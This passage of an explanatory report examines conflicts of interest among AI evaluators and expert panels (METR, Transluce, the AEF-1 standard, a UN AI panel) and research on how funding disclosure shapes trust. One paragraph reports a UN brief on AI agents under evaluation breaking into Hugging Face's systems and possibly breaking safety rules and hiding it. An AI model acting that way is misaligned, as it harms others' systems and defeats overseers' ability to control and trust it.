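Cutting off an evaluator would also bring a company bad publicity. METR could say publicly that Anthropic had ended its access after a critical report, and journalists would notice. The threat of publicity is less effective against smaller changes. A company could take longer to answer requests, give the evaluator a narrower question next time, or invite a friendlier evaluator, and it would be hard to prove that criticism was the reason.

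Transluce may soon be in this position at OpenAI. Both organizations intend to follow the six-week pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore probably write its report on the pilot while negotiating for the access it needs for the broader assessment.

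## Disclosure and recusal rules for AI evaluators and expert panels

Evaluators have written their own rules to deal with pressures like these. Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, which published the AEF-1 standard on December 4, 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. METR (2025) reported that its staff contributed to the standard. So two of the organizations that OpenAI later chose as embedded assessors helped define what counts as an independent evaluation.

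The standard's full title is *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. It runs to about 19 pages and includes a checklist that evaluators can publish with their results, as METR did with its Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. Three of its clauses matter most for conflicts of interest:

- **Control.** Under section 2.2, the company that supplies the AI system must not exercise "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator.
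- **Conflict policy.** Under section 2.3, evaluators must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it.
- **Disclosure.** Under section 2.4, evaluators must clearly disclose potential conflicts that are relevant to the evaluation. More specific items cover shares and employment, including any stake that a competitor of the tested company holds in the evaluator.

Of the three, only the clause on control bans an arrangement outright. The other two mostly rely on evaluators to set their own limits and disclose them to readers.

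### How Transluce applies the rules

In 2025 Transluce received 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted personal donations. It received nothing from the companies themselves. Its policy is to refuse funding that would give a funder editorial control or put a subject off limits. It may sell evaluations to AI companies if it discloses the payment, though it had sold none by early November 2026.

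These figures are useful because Transluce could truthfully have said only that it took no money from AI companies. But they leave out some of the money that AI companies have generated. Transluce counts donors as company employees only if they worked there when they gave. Someone who left Anthropic in June and donated in July would not count toward the 32%, and neither would an outside investor. Transluce also doesn't give the number of donors. If fifty Anthropic employees gave similar amounts, no single one would have much influence, but if one person gave most of the money, losing that donor would hurt Transluce.

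Transluce's recusal rule applies to individuals. At a minimum, it bars people from evaluating a company's systems if they work for that company, or if they, their spouse or a dependent has a significant financial interest in it. If an employee owns shares, a colleague can take over, but recusal doesn't work for donations because they support the whole organization and everyone in it has the same conflict.

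Transluce is assessing OpenAI in a pilot, and OpenAI employees gave 6% of Transluce's revenue. Employees of a direct competitor gave more than five times as much, so a sceptic could suspect Transluce of being too harsh on OpenAI as easily as too lenient. Transluce's policy allows for both suspicions, since Transluce promises that when it reports its results, it will also disclose funding from the assessed company's immediate competitors and their staff.

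METR refuses donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. If Transluce had followed the same rule in 2025, it would have had to replace 38% of its revenue.

METR's test for conflicts among its staff, which Bak-Coleman quotes, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the details would trust the assessment materially less. This is broader than Transluce's minimum rule, and because it doesn't depend on a list of ties, it can cover a close friendship or a job offer that a checklist would miss. Its weakness is that METR's staff have to guess what an outsider would think, and most people find their own colleagues more trustworthy than a stranger would. The test applies only to people working on an assessment, so it doesn't cover METR's donors.

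### The letter on embedded evaluators

In September 2026, days after AI companies had promised to let evaluators work inside them, the Forum called for stronger protections in an open letter. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has attracted more than 200 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of several evaluation groups. It sets five conditions:

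1. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts. No frontier AI company owns or governs them or does other significant business with them, and their pay does not depend on what they find.
2. Companies bring in several evaluators with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. Companies may remove information only to protect a short list of interests, such as customers' data and public safety, and only through a process with a time limit.
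4. Companies do not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have good reason to expect that their funding will continue after a bad report.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work.

Members of the Forum have been working under weaker terms than the letter's. Transluce does not have employee-level access at OpenAI, and Anthropic had much broader power to cut material from METR's November report than the letter would allow. The letter may still have helped as a bargaining position, and both evaluators published their terms, so readers can see where they fall short. But both took the work even though the letter's "minimum" conditions were not met.

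The condition on pay is also narrow, because it forbids only pay that depends on the findings. Evaluators may still charge for their work, and Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that they should receive fair compensation. Such a rule would have done little to fix Gujarat's old audit system, where auditors benefited from a reputation for leniency rather than from a bonus for each clean report. The condition on continued funding comes closer to solving this problem, but the letter does not name a funder.

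Editorial control is hard to check from outside, even when evaluators are open about it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto the review. Anthropic removed nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. This is reassuring about that review, but readers learn of a veto this way only when the company doesn't use it, because a vetoed review is never published. METR could avoid this problem by announcing each review before it starts. The agreement predates METR's employee-like access, and Jurkovic and colleagues expected later work to have different terms.

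All these rules are voluntary. The letter's signatories want governments or standards bodies to make such conditions more formal and enforce them. The EU's AI Office has held a workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators of the most powerful general-purpose models should be, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

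### Gaps in AEF-1

After Bak-Coleman published his first essay on AI evaluators, people involved with the Forum pointed him to the AEF-1 standard. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard has "glaring loopholes".

He illustrates them with an invented example. A brother and sister start an AI company with money from their father. The brother gives his shares to his sister and leaves to found an evaluation group, which their father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary, with new shares. He also worries that a harsh report would mean no more invitations to evaluate the company. He writes a favourable report and takes the job. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in AEF-1's checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

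The word "specific" matters because section 2.4 also has a general duty to disclose potential conflicts. A job offer from the company under evaluation is plainly a potential conflict, so an evaluator who hid one would break the standard. But the brother could complete the checklist truthfully and still leave readers unaware that anything was wrong.

#### Past and future jobs

Bak-Coleman's complaint about employment is correct, judging by the wording he quotes. The checklist question covers only staff who "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors." Someone who left the company last month, or will join it next month, can truthfully answer no.

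Bak-Coleman gives three examples. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic included an evaluator who was in talks with the company about a job. A former OpenAI consultant, listed by OpenAI as a contributor to its safety report on GPT-4o, later helped write a Transluce report that evaluated the same model. A former OpenAI employee worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist did not list the earlier job. He does not show that any of these ties changed a result.

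The first example is less damaging to METR than it seems, because Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is the disclosure section of METR's own report. METR disclosed the conflict even though it answered no to the checklist question. A stricter rule might have kept that person off the assessment, but none of the three clauses would have required that.

Academic journals require authors to declare relevant ties, including past jobs, within a look-back period, such as four years at PNAS. A similar rule would have covered the former OpenAI employee at METR but not the talks with Anthropic about a job, because a look-back period applies only to past ties. AEF-1 would need a separate question about job offers and applications.

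The table shows how the existing rules treat several ties between an evaluator and the company under evaluation.

| The evaluator... | AEF-1's specific questions | Transluce's minimum recusal rule |
|---|---|---|
| works for the company now | Covered | Must step aside |
| left the company last year | Not covered | May take part, unless they kept a significant financial interest |
| is discussing a job with the company | Not covered | May take part |
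| has a sister who owns shares in it | Not covered | May take part |

METR's test could catch all of these, depending on the details and on who applies it.

A rule covering the past four years of employment makes more sense for disclosure than for recusal. Disclosing an old job takes one sentence, but barring everyone who worked at a frontier AI company in that period would exclude many of the people who know how those companies train their models. People who are negotiating a job with the company they are evaluating should probably step aside, because they could gain by pleasing it and the conflict will soon be over.

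Bak-Coleman also mocks the standard's length, noting that the medical journal editors' committee covers conflicts of interest in about a page. This is a little unfair, because AEF-1 also deals with evaluators' access and transparency. His complaint about its sources is stronger. Almost all of the standard's 39 references are about AI, and about a third are to its authors' own work, although other fields have decades of experience with conflicts of interest.

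#### Control by a competitor

Section 2.2 covers control by the company whose system the evaluator is testing, but does not expressly bar control by a rival. OpenAI could in principle control an organization that evaluates Anthropic. The evaluator would have to disclose any shares OpenAI held in it, but could still do the work. The Forum's September letter mostly closes this gap for embedded evaluators, because it would stop any frontier AI company from owning or governing one.

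Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, in which Anthropic invested in April 2025. It is unclear whether Anthropic still holds the stake, and nothing public shows that it has any control over Goodfire. If it does hold shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would not bar it from working at OpenAI. An early investor often owns only a small part of a company, so this is weak evidence that a loophole is being used. Confidentiality may be the more practical concern, since Goodfire will help debug OpenAI's training and Anthropic would presumably like to know how that training works.

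Medicine has a clearer rule on competitors. When the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write treatment guidelines, they count a panel member's tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a drug or device that competes with one in the guideline. Members with such a tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations it affects.

AI evaluators seldom vote, but they could still let experts with a conflict of interest share what they know without taking part in the decision. For example, a former OpenAI engineer could explain to colleagues how OpenAI monitors its models, then leave them to decide whether the monitoring is good enough. This would keep scarce expertise available, but a persuasive expert can sway a decision without having a vote, especially if nobody else in the room understands the system as well.

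#### The promise of future access

Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with the pressure on evaluators who need a company's permission for future access. If the company has offered them nothing, they have no tie to disclose, and recusal would leave nobody to do the work, because every evaluator who needs that permission has the same conflict.

The Forum's letter partly addresses the problem by calling for protection from retaliation, but a company that doesn't renew an agreement may not look as if it is retaliating. It would be better for companies to promise access for several assessments in advance. Transluce would then not have to negotiate its next assessment of OpenAI while writing up the first.

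### The UN's scientific panel on AI

Expert panels have similar conflicts when they assess AI companies. The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, and its 40 experts first met in March 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that such bodies lose authority if they cannot balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy. It focuses mainly on pressure from governments, but the panel's first public dispute over independence was about donor money.

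On September 21, 2026, the panel published its first brief, about a breach in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel was most concerned that today's training may give agents their own goals, and that agents may then deliberately break safety rules and hide it, according to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

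Four days later, the British outlet Byline Times published *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), which reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it was assessing, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

An acknowledged conflict does not show that the brief was biased, and this brief was hardly favourable to OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said the incident "raises serious questions about the way AI agents are currently trained." As with METR's donors, the ties might affect the panel's choice of subjects more than its treatment of a particular company. But a real break-in by AI agents was an obvious topic for a first brief, with or without those ties.

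Indirect ties are hard to avoid on a panel like this. Bengio founded LawZero, which received a grant from the Alignment Project, a fund backed in part by OpenAI. Nothing shows that OpenAI's money went to LawZero, and many people would not consider this a conflict. A written rule would let the panel settle such questions before it publishes.

Recusal is also easier for a panel of 40 than for a small evaluator. If ten members had ties to OpenAI or its investors, the other 30 could still vote on a brief about the company. The ten could contribute what they know under a rule like the heart associations', and the panel could list their ties in the brief.

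### Philosophers and AI company money

In 2026 a group of philosophers published an open letter asking journals in their field to make authors disclose ties to the AI industry. It had more than 150 signatories within days, according to *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, an essay by a philosopher who supports the letter's central proposal but disagrees with much of the rest. Some philosophy journals already require such disclosure.

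Philosophy may need such a rule too, even though readers of a philosophy paper have the whole argument in front of them, while readers of a drug trial can't see results that the company left out. The essay argues that funding can still influence which questions philosophers raise, which objections they take seriously and how strongly they state their conclusions. Companies could also create a selection effect by funding philosophers who sincerely believe that a world without work can be meaningful. The essay also suggests that companies may benefit from funding research on whether AI threatens human existence, because it makes their technology look historically powerful.

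Some of the letter's demands are harder to defend. It would have authors disclose "close personal relationships with employees of relevant companies", which could expose the private life of someone who never agreed to it. METR protected privacy by saying only that some of its staff had strong social ties to people at AI companies, but such a general statement tells readers little. The letter also calls for disclosures about papers published before any such rule existed. The essay's author thinks that a journal should perhaps correct a paper with an undisclosed tie, but not retract it.

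A broader objection is that philosophers are already biased against AI. The essay claims that most work on the ethics of AI is negative, that critical papers are easier to publish, and that chatbots have made professors' jobs harder. On this view, a few philosophers with company funding would make the field more balanced. But the essay gives no count of papers to show that most work is negative, and a company has no reason to fund whatever the field lacks. Even if the objection is right, it is not an argument against disclosure, because disclosure would not stop anyone from publishing.

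The essay also argues that the letter pays too little attention to other funders. The Mellon Foundation, which dominates humanities funding in the United States, decided in 2020 to prioritize social justice in all its grants, and some academics report reshaping their research to fit. The letter recommends disclosure for all externally funded research, however, so its signatories might well agree that Mellon's grantees should disclose their funding too. The essay itself discloses a grant from the PPE Research Consortium and the John Templeton Foundation, and states that none of its author's funding has come from the AI industry.

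Finally, the author worries that disclosure will lead to bans or informal punishment. The letter gives grounds for this worry by suggesting that journals "may wish to do more than require disclosure." Medicine has a precedent, since the BMJ at first opposed a ban on tobacco-funded papers but adopted one in 2013. By then, though, the tobacco companies' internal documents had been public for years, and a federal judge had found that the companies had defrauded consumers. A philosophy journal that today banned papers funded by AI companies would have no comparable evidence.

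## Whether the public trusts research that companies helped fund

Disclosure only helps if readers respond to it sensibly, and that is hard because perceived bias and actual bias can differ. Perceived bias is how far people think money has slanted a result, and actual bias is how far it has. There are four possible combinations:

| | The research is sound | The research is biased |
|---|---|---|
| **People trust it** | They act on good evidence | They act on bad evidence |
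| **People distrust it** | They ignore good evidence | They avoid being misled but still lack an answer |

The tobacco industry benefited from misplaced trust, because readers of reviews that called passive smoking harmless usually couldn't tell who had paid for the reviews. Misplaced distrust also does harm, since a doctor who dismisses a good trial because a drug company paid for it may withhold a drug that works. In AI, a company-funded test that wrongly finds a model safe could lead to a dangerous release, but lawmakers won't act on a correct warning if they dismiss it as publicity.

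If readers can't tell which researchers have conflicts of interest, they may also distrust those who have no company ties. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) found in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* that only 2% of the economists they surveyed thought academic economists disclosed their conflicts properly.

### Doctors and made-up drug trials

The best-known experiment on funding and trust is *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012). The researchers wrote abstracts for trials of three invented drugs. They randomly gave each trial high, medium or low rigour by changing features such as its size, its blinding and the number of patients who dropped out. They also varied what the abstract disclosed about funding. Of about 500 internists they approached, 269 took part.

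The doctors had more confidence in rigorous trials than in weak ones, but among equally rigorous trials, they were less willing to believe those a company had funded. They were about half as willing to prescribe a drug after a company-funded trial as after one funded by NIH, according to Barrios and colleagues. Some of that gap probably reflects trust in NIH rather than distrust of companies, because NIH funding inspired the most confidence of the three kinds of disclosure, as NEJM Clinician reported.

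The doctors also knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding disclosures, according to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012). That could have made them more suspicious of company funding than they would be when skimming a journal.

A later experiment, whose purpose was hidden from participants, found no such effect. For *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (2019), Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues sent Dutch psychiatrists an abstract about an invented antipsychotic drug. Some versions disclosed that a drug company had funded the trial and that one author was its consultant. The 393 psychiatrists in the analysis rated the credibility of these versions 4.64 out of 10 on average and that of the others 4.76, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

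When asked afterwards, these psychiatrists strongly agreed that a drug company can influence a study's results, with an average score of 8 out of 10. But they didn't apply that belief to the abstract in front of them, or perhaps didn't notice the funding line. They found the trial less credible when the drug had succeeded (4.29) than when it had failed (5.10), whoever had paid for it. A trial with general practitioners, *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, also found no evidence that such statements had a large effect on doctors' confidence.

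No meta-analysis appears to have combined these experiments, although Iordanou, Antoniou and De Vos (2026), in *Public Trust in Science*, reviewed 124 studies of trust in science more broadly. A 2010 review covered 20 articles on financial ties in medicine. In most of the studies, people said they worried about such ties and wanted to know about them, but patients did not seem much less likely to join a trial because of them. People's stated views on company money therefore do not reliably predict how they will act.

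### Does adding other partners restore trust?

The experiments with doctors compared one funder with another. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* (Besley, McCright and colleagues, 2017) is more relevant to co-funding because it tested partnerships with several members. Americans read about a planned study of whether small amounts of trans fats in food are harmful. Each person was shown one of the 15 possible combinations of four partners: the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, a government health agency (the CDC) and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a nonprofit. A second experiment asked about genetically modified grains, with the Food and Drug Administration as the government partner.

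People rated how fairly they expected each partnership to behave, such as whether it would hide findings its members disliked. The table gives average scores out of 7 for the combinations most relevant to co-funding.

| Partners | Trans fats | Modified grains |
|---|---|---|
| Kellogg's alone | 3.64 | 3.95 |
| Kellogg's, the university and the agency | 4.23 | 3.95 |
| Kellogg's and all three others | 4.56 | 4.80 |
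| The three others without Kellogg's | 5.29 | 5.03 |

Adding a university and a government agency to Kellogg's made no clear difference in either experiment. But the average for each combination comes from only 26 to 48 people, so the estimates across all 15 combinations are more reliable. Including Kellogg's lowered the fairness score by 0.92 points in the first experiment (526 people) and 0.73 in the second (627 people). Including the nonprofit raised it by 0.41 and 0.27. The university's effect was small and not statistically significant, and the government agency's was close to zero.

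In a third experiment, people explained their views in writing. Of the 120 who read about a partnership with Kellogg's, 69% called the company a problem and 30% thought the other partners might keep it in check. Some only hoped this would happen, and a few thought Kellogg's could easily manipulate the CDC.

Kimin Eom, a researcher at the Australian National University, found in a study that information about scientists' financial motives lowers trust, and has suggested that universities and governments co-fund and co-manage research with industry (ANU Reporter, 2024). But Besley and colleagues' results suggest that this arrangement would do little to make company money acceptable to the public.

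But people in these experiments learned only who the partners were, not who was paying, who controlled the data or whether Kellogg's could block publication. A description of the Health Effects Institute's separate committees might have reassured them more than another partner's name did. Pew Research Center found that 58% of Americans say they trust research findings less if industry groups funded the work, and 52% say they trust them more if an independent committee has reviewed them.

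### Control over the results

Barrios and colleagues tested how much the details matter. They described findings from nine studies to a representative sample of 1,500 American adults and to two groups of academic economists. Participants first said how much they believed a finding, then learned of a possible conflict of interest and said how it changed their trust. On average, trust fell by 28%. The table shows some of the conflicts, which came from studies of different subjects.

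| What people learned | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| An interested company had paid the author a $10,000 consulting fee | −37% |
| An interested company had paid the author a $1 million consulting fee | −44% |
| The industry supplied private data, and the result was bad for it | −13% |
| The industry supplied private data, and the result was good for it | −27% |
| The company that supplied the data could review the paper before release | −52% |
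| The company that supplied the data had given up its right to review | +12% |

The percentages are rough because people chose from answers such as "somewhat" or "seriously", which Barrios and colleagues converted to changes of 20% and 50%. They had also told participants that the survey was about conflicts of interest.

The comparisons between conflicts are still informative. Raising the fee a hundredfold lowered trust by only another 7 percentage points, while a company's right to review the paper lowered trust more than any other conflict in the survey. If the same is true of AI, Anthropic's power to redact METR's reports may reduce METR's credibility more than free tokens do.

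Giving up the right to review raised economists' trust by about 20% but the general public's by only 3%, an increase that could have been due to chance. An AI evaluator that publishes a detailed contract may therefore persuade other researchers without persuading many voters.

Trust fell even when a result based on private data was bad for the industry. Company bias would produce the opposite result, so this distrust may be misplaced, though people could also reasonably object that outsiders can't check private data.

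Experts were more forgiving of conflicts of interest in their own field. When a study was about financial trading and its author had received a $1 million consulting fee, trust fell by 15% among financial economists and 36% among economists who study industries and competition. When the study was about supermarket mergers and its author had earned $400,000 as a company's expert witness, trust fell by 39% among financial economists and 23% among those who study industries and competition. Barrios and colleagues infer that people underestimate bias among their closest colleagues. This raises a doubt about METR's reasonable-outsider test, because METR's own staff apply it.

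### When disclosure backfires

Almost every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure, according to *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah). But disclosure changes the behaviour of the person who discloses as well as the person who listens. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) showed this with people who advised others on the value of jars of coins. Some advisers earned more if the other person guessed high. Disclosing this incentive could make their advice even more exaggerated, and listeners generally did not discount the advice enough.

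Suppose a jar holds $20 and a biased adviser says it holds $24. A listener who doesn't know about the adviser's conflict of interest believes this and guesses $4 too high. Now suppose the adviser discloses the conflict but says $28. If the listener subtracts $2 to be safe, the guess is $26, which is $6 too high, so the disclosure has left the listener worse off.

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) studies two reasons why advisers may give more biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest. One is strategic, since an adviser who expects listeners to discount the advice can exaggerate to compensate. The other is moral licensing, in which an adviser who has given fair warning feels freer to mislead.

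Later experiments have produced mixed results on how often disclosure backfires. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, explain that feedback, penalties and social norms may prevent it from backfiring. But they doubt that the experiments in which disclosure helped apply to medicine, because it worked best when the experiment made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying on purpose. Doctors and scientists with a conflict of interest usually believe what they say, so disclosing the conflict gives readers little idea how much to discount their claims.

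Competition may also keep advisers honest. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. That is less reassuring for AI, because the people who rely on an evaluation seldom choose the evaluator. If AI companies choose the evaluator, competition could reward leniency, as it did among Gujarat's pollution auditors.

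A published study is also quite different from advice about a jar of coins, because a scientist has to describe a method that others can criticize, while an adviser can name any number. I therefore expect exaggeration to be a greater danger in judgements, such as whether a company's safeguards are adequate, than in benchmark scores that someone else can check.

### Whom people trust to test AI

Recent surveys show that Americans want outsiders to check AI systems. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes a Gallup survey in which 72% said independent experts should test AI systems for safety before release, while 48% said the government should and 37% said the companies themselves should. Brundage and colleagues cite similar polling results when they argue for private auditors.

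In a June 2026 survey of 1,690 Americans, 89% wanted independent third parties to review the most powerful models (Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?*, 2026). To judge a model's safety, 30% trusted the US government more and 14% trusted Anthropic more, so most people chose neither. The government and Anthropic were in a public dispute at the time, which may have affected the answers.

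Polls by campaign groups have found similar views. In AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), 62% of likely voters preferred safety standards that the government sets and checks, and 24% preferred company-led ones. That question didn't offer independent evaluators as an option. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that Americans ranked scientific organizations and national regulators above AI companies when asked who should determine how advanced AI develops.

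People's views of partnerships are harder to interpret. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 Americans in early 2025 whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. Public-private and multinational partnerships were more popular than the US government or private companies alone, but the most common answer was "none of the above". In Britain, 84% of people fear that the government will put its partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest, according to Ada Lovelace Institute polling reported by TechRound. People may like the idea of a partnership more than a particular one, especially when they know which company is involved.

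None of these surveys asked who should pay the evaluator. "Independent experts" could mean a consulting firm that Anthropic pays, a nonprofit that lives on donations or a university team with a government grant. No published experiment appears to have varied who pays for an AI evaluation either, but one would be fairly easy to run:

1. Give each participant a short report on whether a new model can help with cyberattacks, without revealing that the study is about funding.
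2. Randomly vary who paid for the test: the model's developer, a rival company, the government, a charity, a common industry fund, or the developer and the government together.
3. Separately vary who chose the evaluator, whether the developer could cut material from the report, how rigorous the test was, and whether it found a danger.
4. Ask how likely the finding is to be true and whether the company should delay the model's release.

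If people's ratings varied about as much as in Besley and colleagues' experiments, the experiment would need roughly 400 people per funder, or 2,400 in all, to detect a difference of 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. Varying the rigour of the tests matters most, because it would show whether people believe a careless government test more than a careful company-funded one. The same experiment with AI researchers and legislative staff would show whether they respond differently from the public.

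### Should the appearance of independence matter?

One view is that evaluators need to look independent as well as be independent, because oversight depends on public consent. Sargent and colleagues argue that people may resist even a technically sound system if they distrust the institution that runs it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* describes a growing literature in which researchers argue that evidence about AI is credible only if outsiders can examine models independently of their developers. Besley and colleagues found that people who thought a partnership was fair were also more willing to use its results and more likely to want the government to pay attention to them.

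NIH acted on similar reasoning when it stopped the alcohol trial, whose results few people would have trusted. But a company can also buy the appearance of independence, as the tobacco industry did with its council's scientific board. Making research look more independent without reducing its bias makes things worse, because people then trust research they were right to doubt.

Others argue that judging work by its funder leads people to reject sound findings. Kesselheim and colleagues worried that doctors doubted even large, well-designed trials, and wrote that a trial's rigour, "not its funding disclosure, should be a primary determinant of its credibility" (quoted by the Petrie-Flom Center, 2012). *Conflicts of Interest in Nutrition* says that industry funding has become a stigma and that reviewers personally attack authors who declare it. It argues that, short of fraud, any corrupting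 influence on a study should show in its protocol, design and analysis.

The evidence from medicine contradicts that last claim, since Cochrane's quality checks could not explain why company-funded studies favoured their sponsors. It is therefore reasonable to take the funder into account, though it is harder to decide how much weight to give it.

A rough calculation suggests how much less reliable a favourable drug trial is when a company funds it. Assume that 100 of 200 drugs work, and that independent trials find a benefit for 80 of those 100 and, by mistake, for 5 of the others. A favourable independent result is then right 94% of the time (80 out of 85). If company funding turned a fifth of the unfavourable results into favourable ones, the companies' trials would find a benefit for 84 drugs that work and 24 that don't. That makes 108 favourable results, 1.27 times as many as in the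 independent trials, which matches Cochrane's estimate. A favourable company-funded result would be right 78% of the time (84 out of 108).

Ignoring the funder would make a reader 16 percentage points too confident (94% instead of 78%), while rejecting the trial would leave them at 50%, which is 28 points too low. Rejecting company-funded work is therefore the bigger mistake in this example. The right discount may be smaller than the one used here, because the calculation counts Cochrane's whole gap as bias, and some of the gap probably comes from companies choosing better drugs to test.

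The tobacco reviews are very different because authors with industry ties almost always concluded that passive smoking was harmless. Readers learned almost nothing from another such review, so it was sensible to ignore it.

Nobody has measured a funding effect in AI evaluation, so readers can't tell whether to trust a favourable result from a company-funded test somewhat less or hardly at all. They also can't judge a test by its methods alone if the company has removed evidence. Barrios and colleagues want academic journals to publish the terms of access to company data, and to reject papers when the company that supplied the data can review them for more than confidentiality. AI evaluators could adopt the same rules, which would give readers more information than the funder's name.
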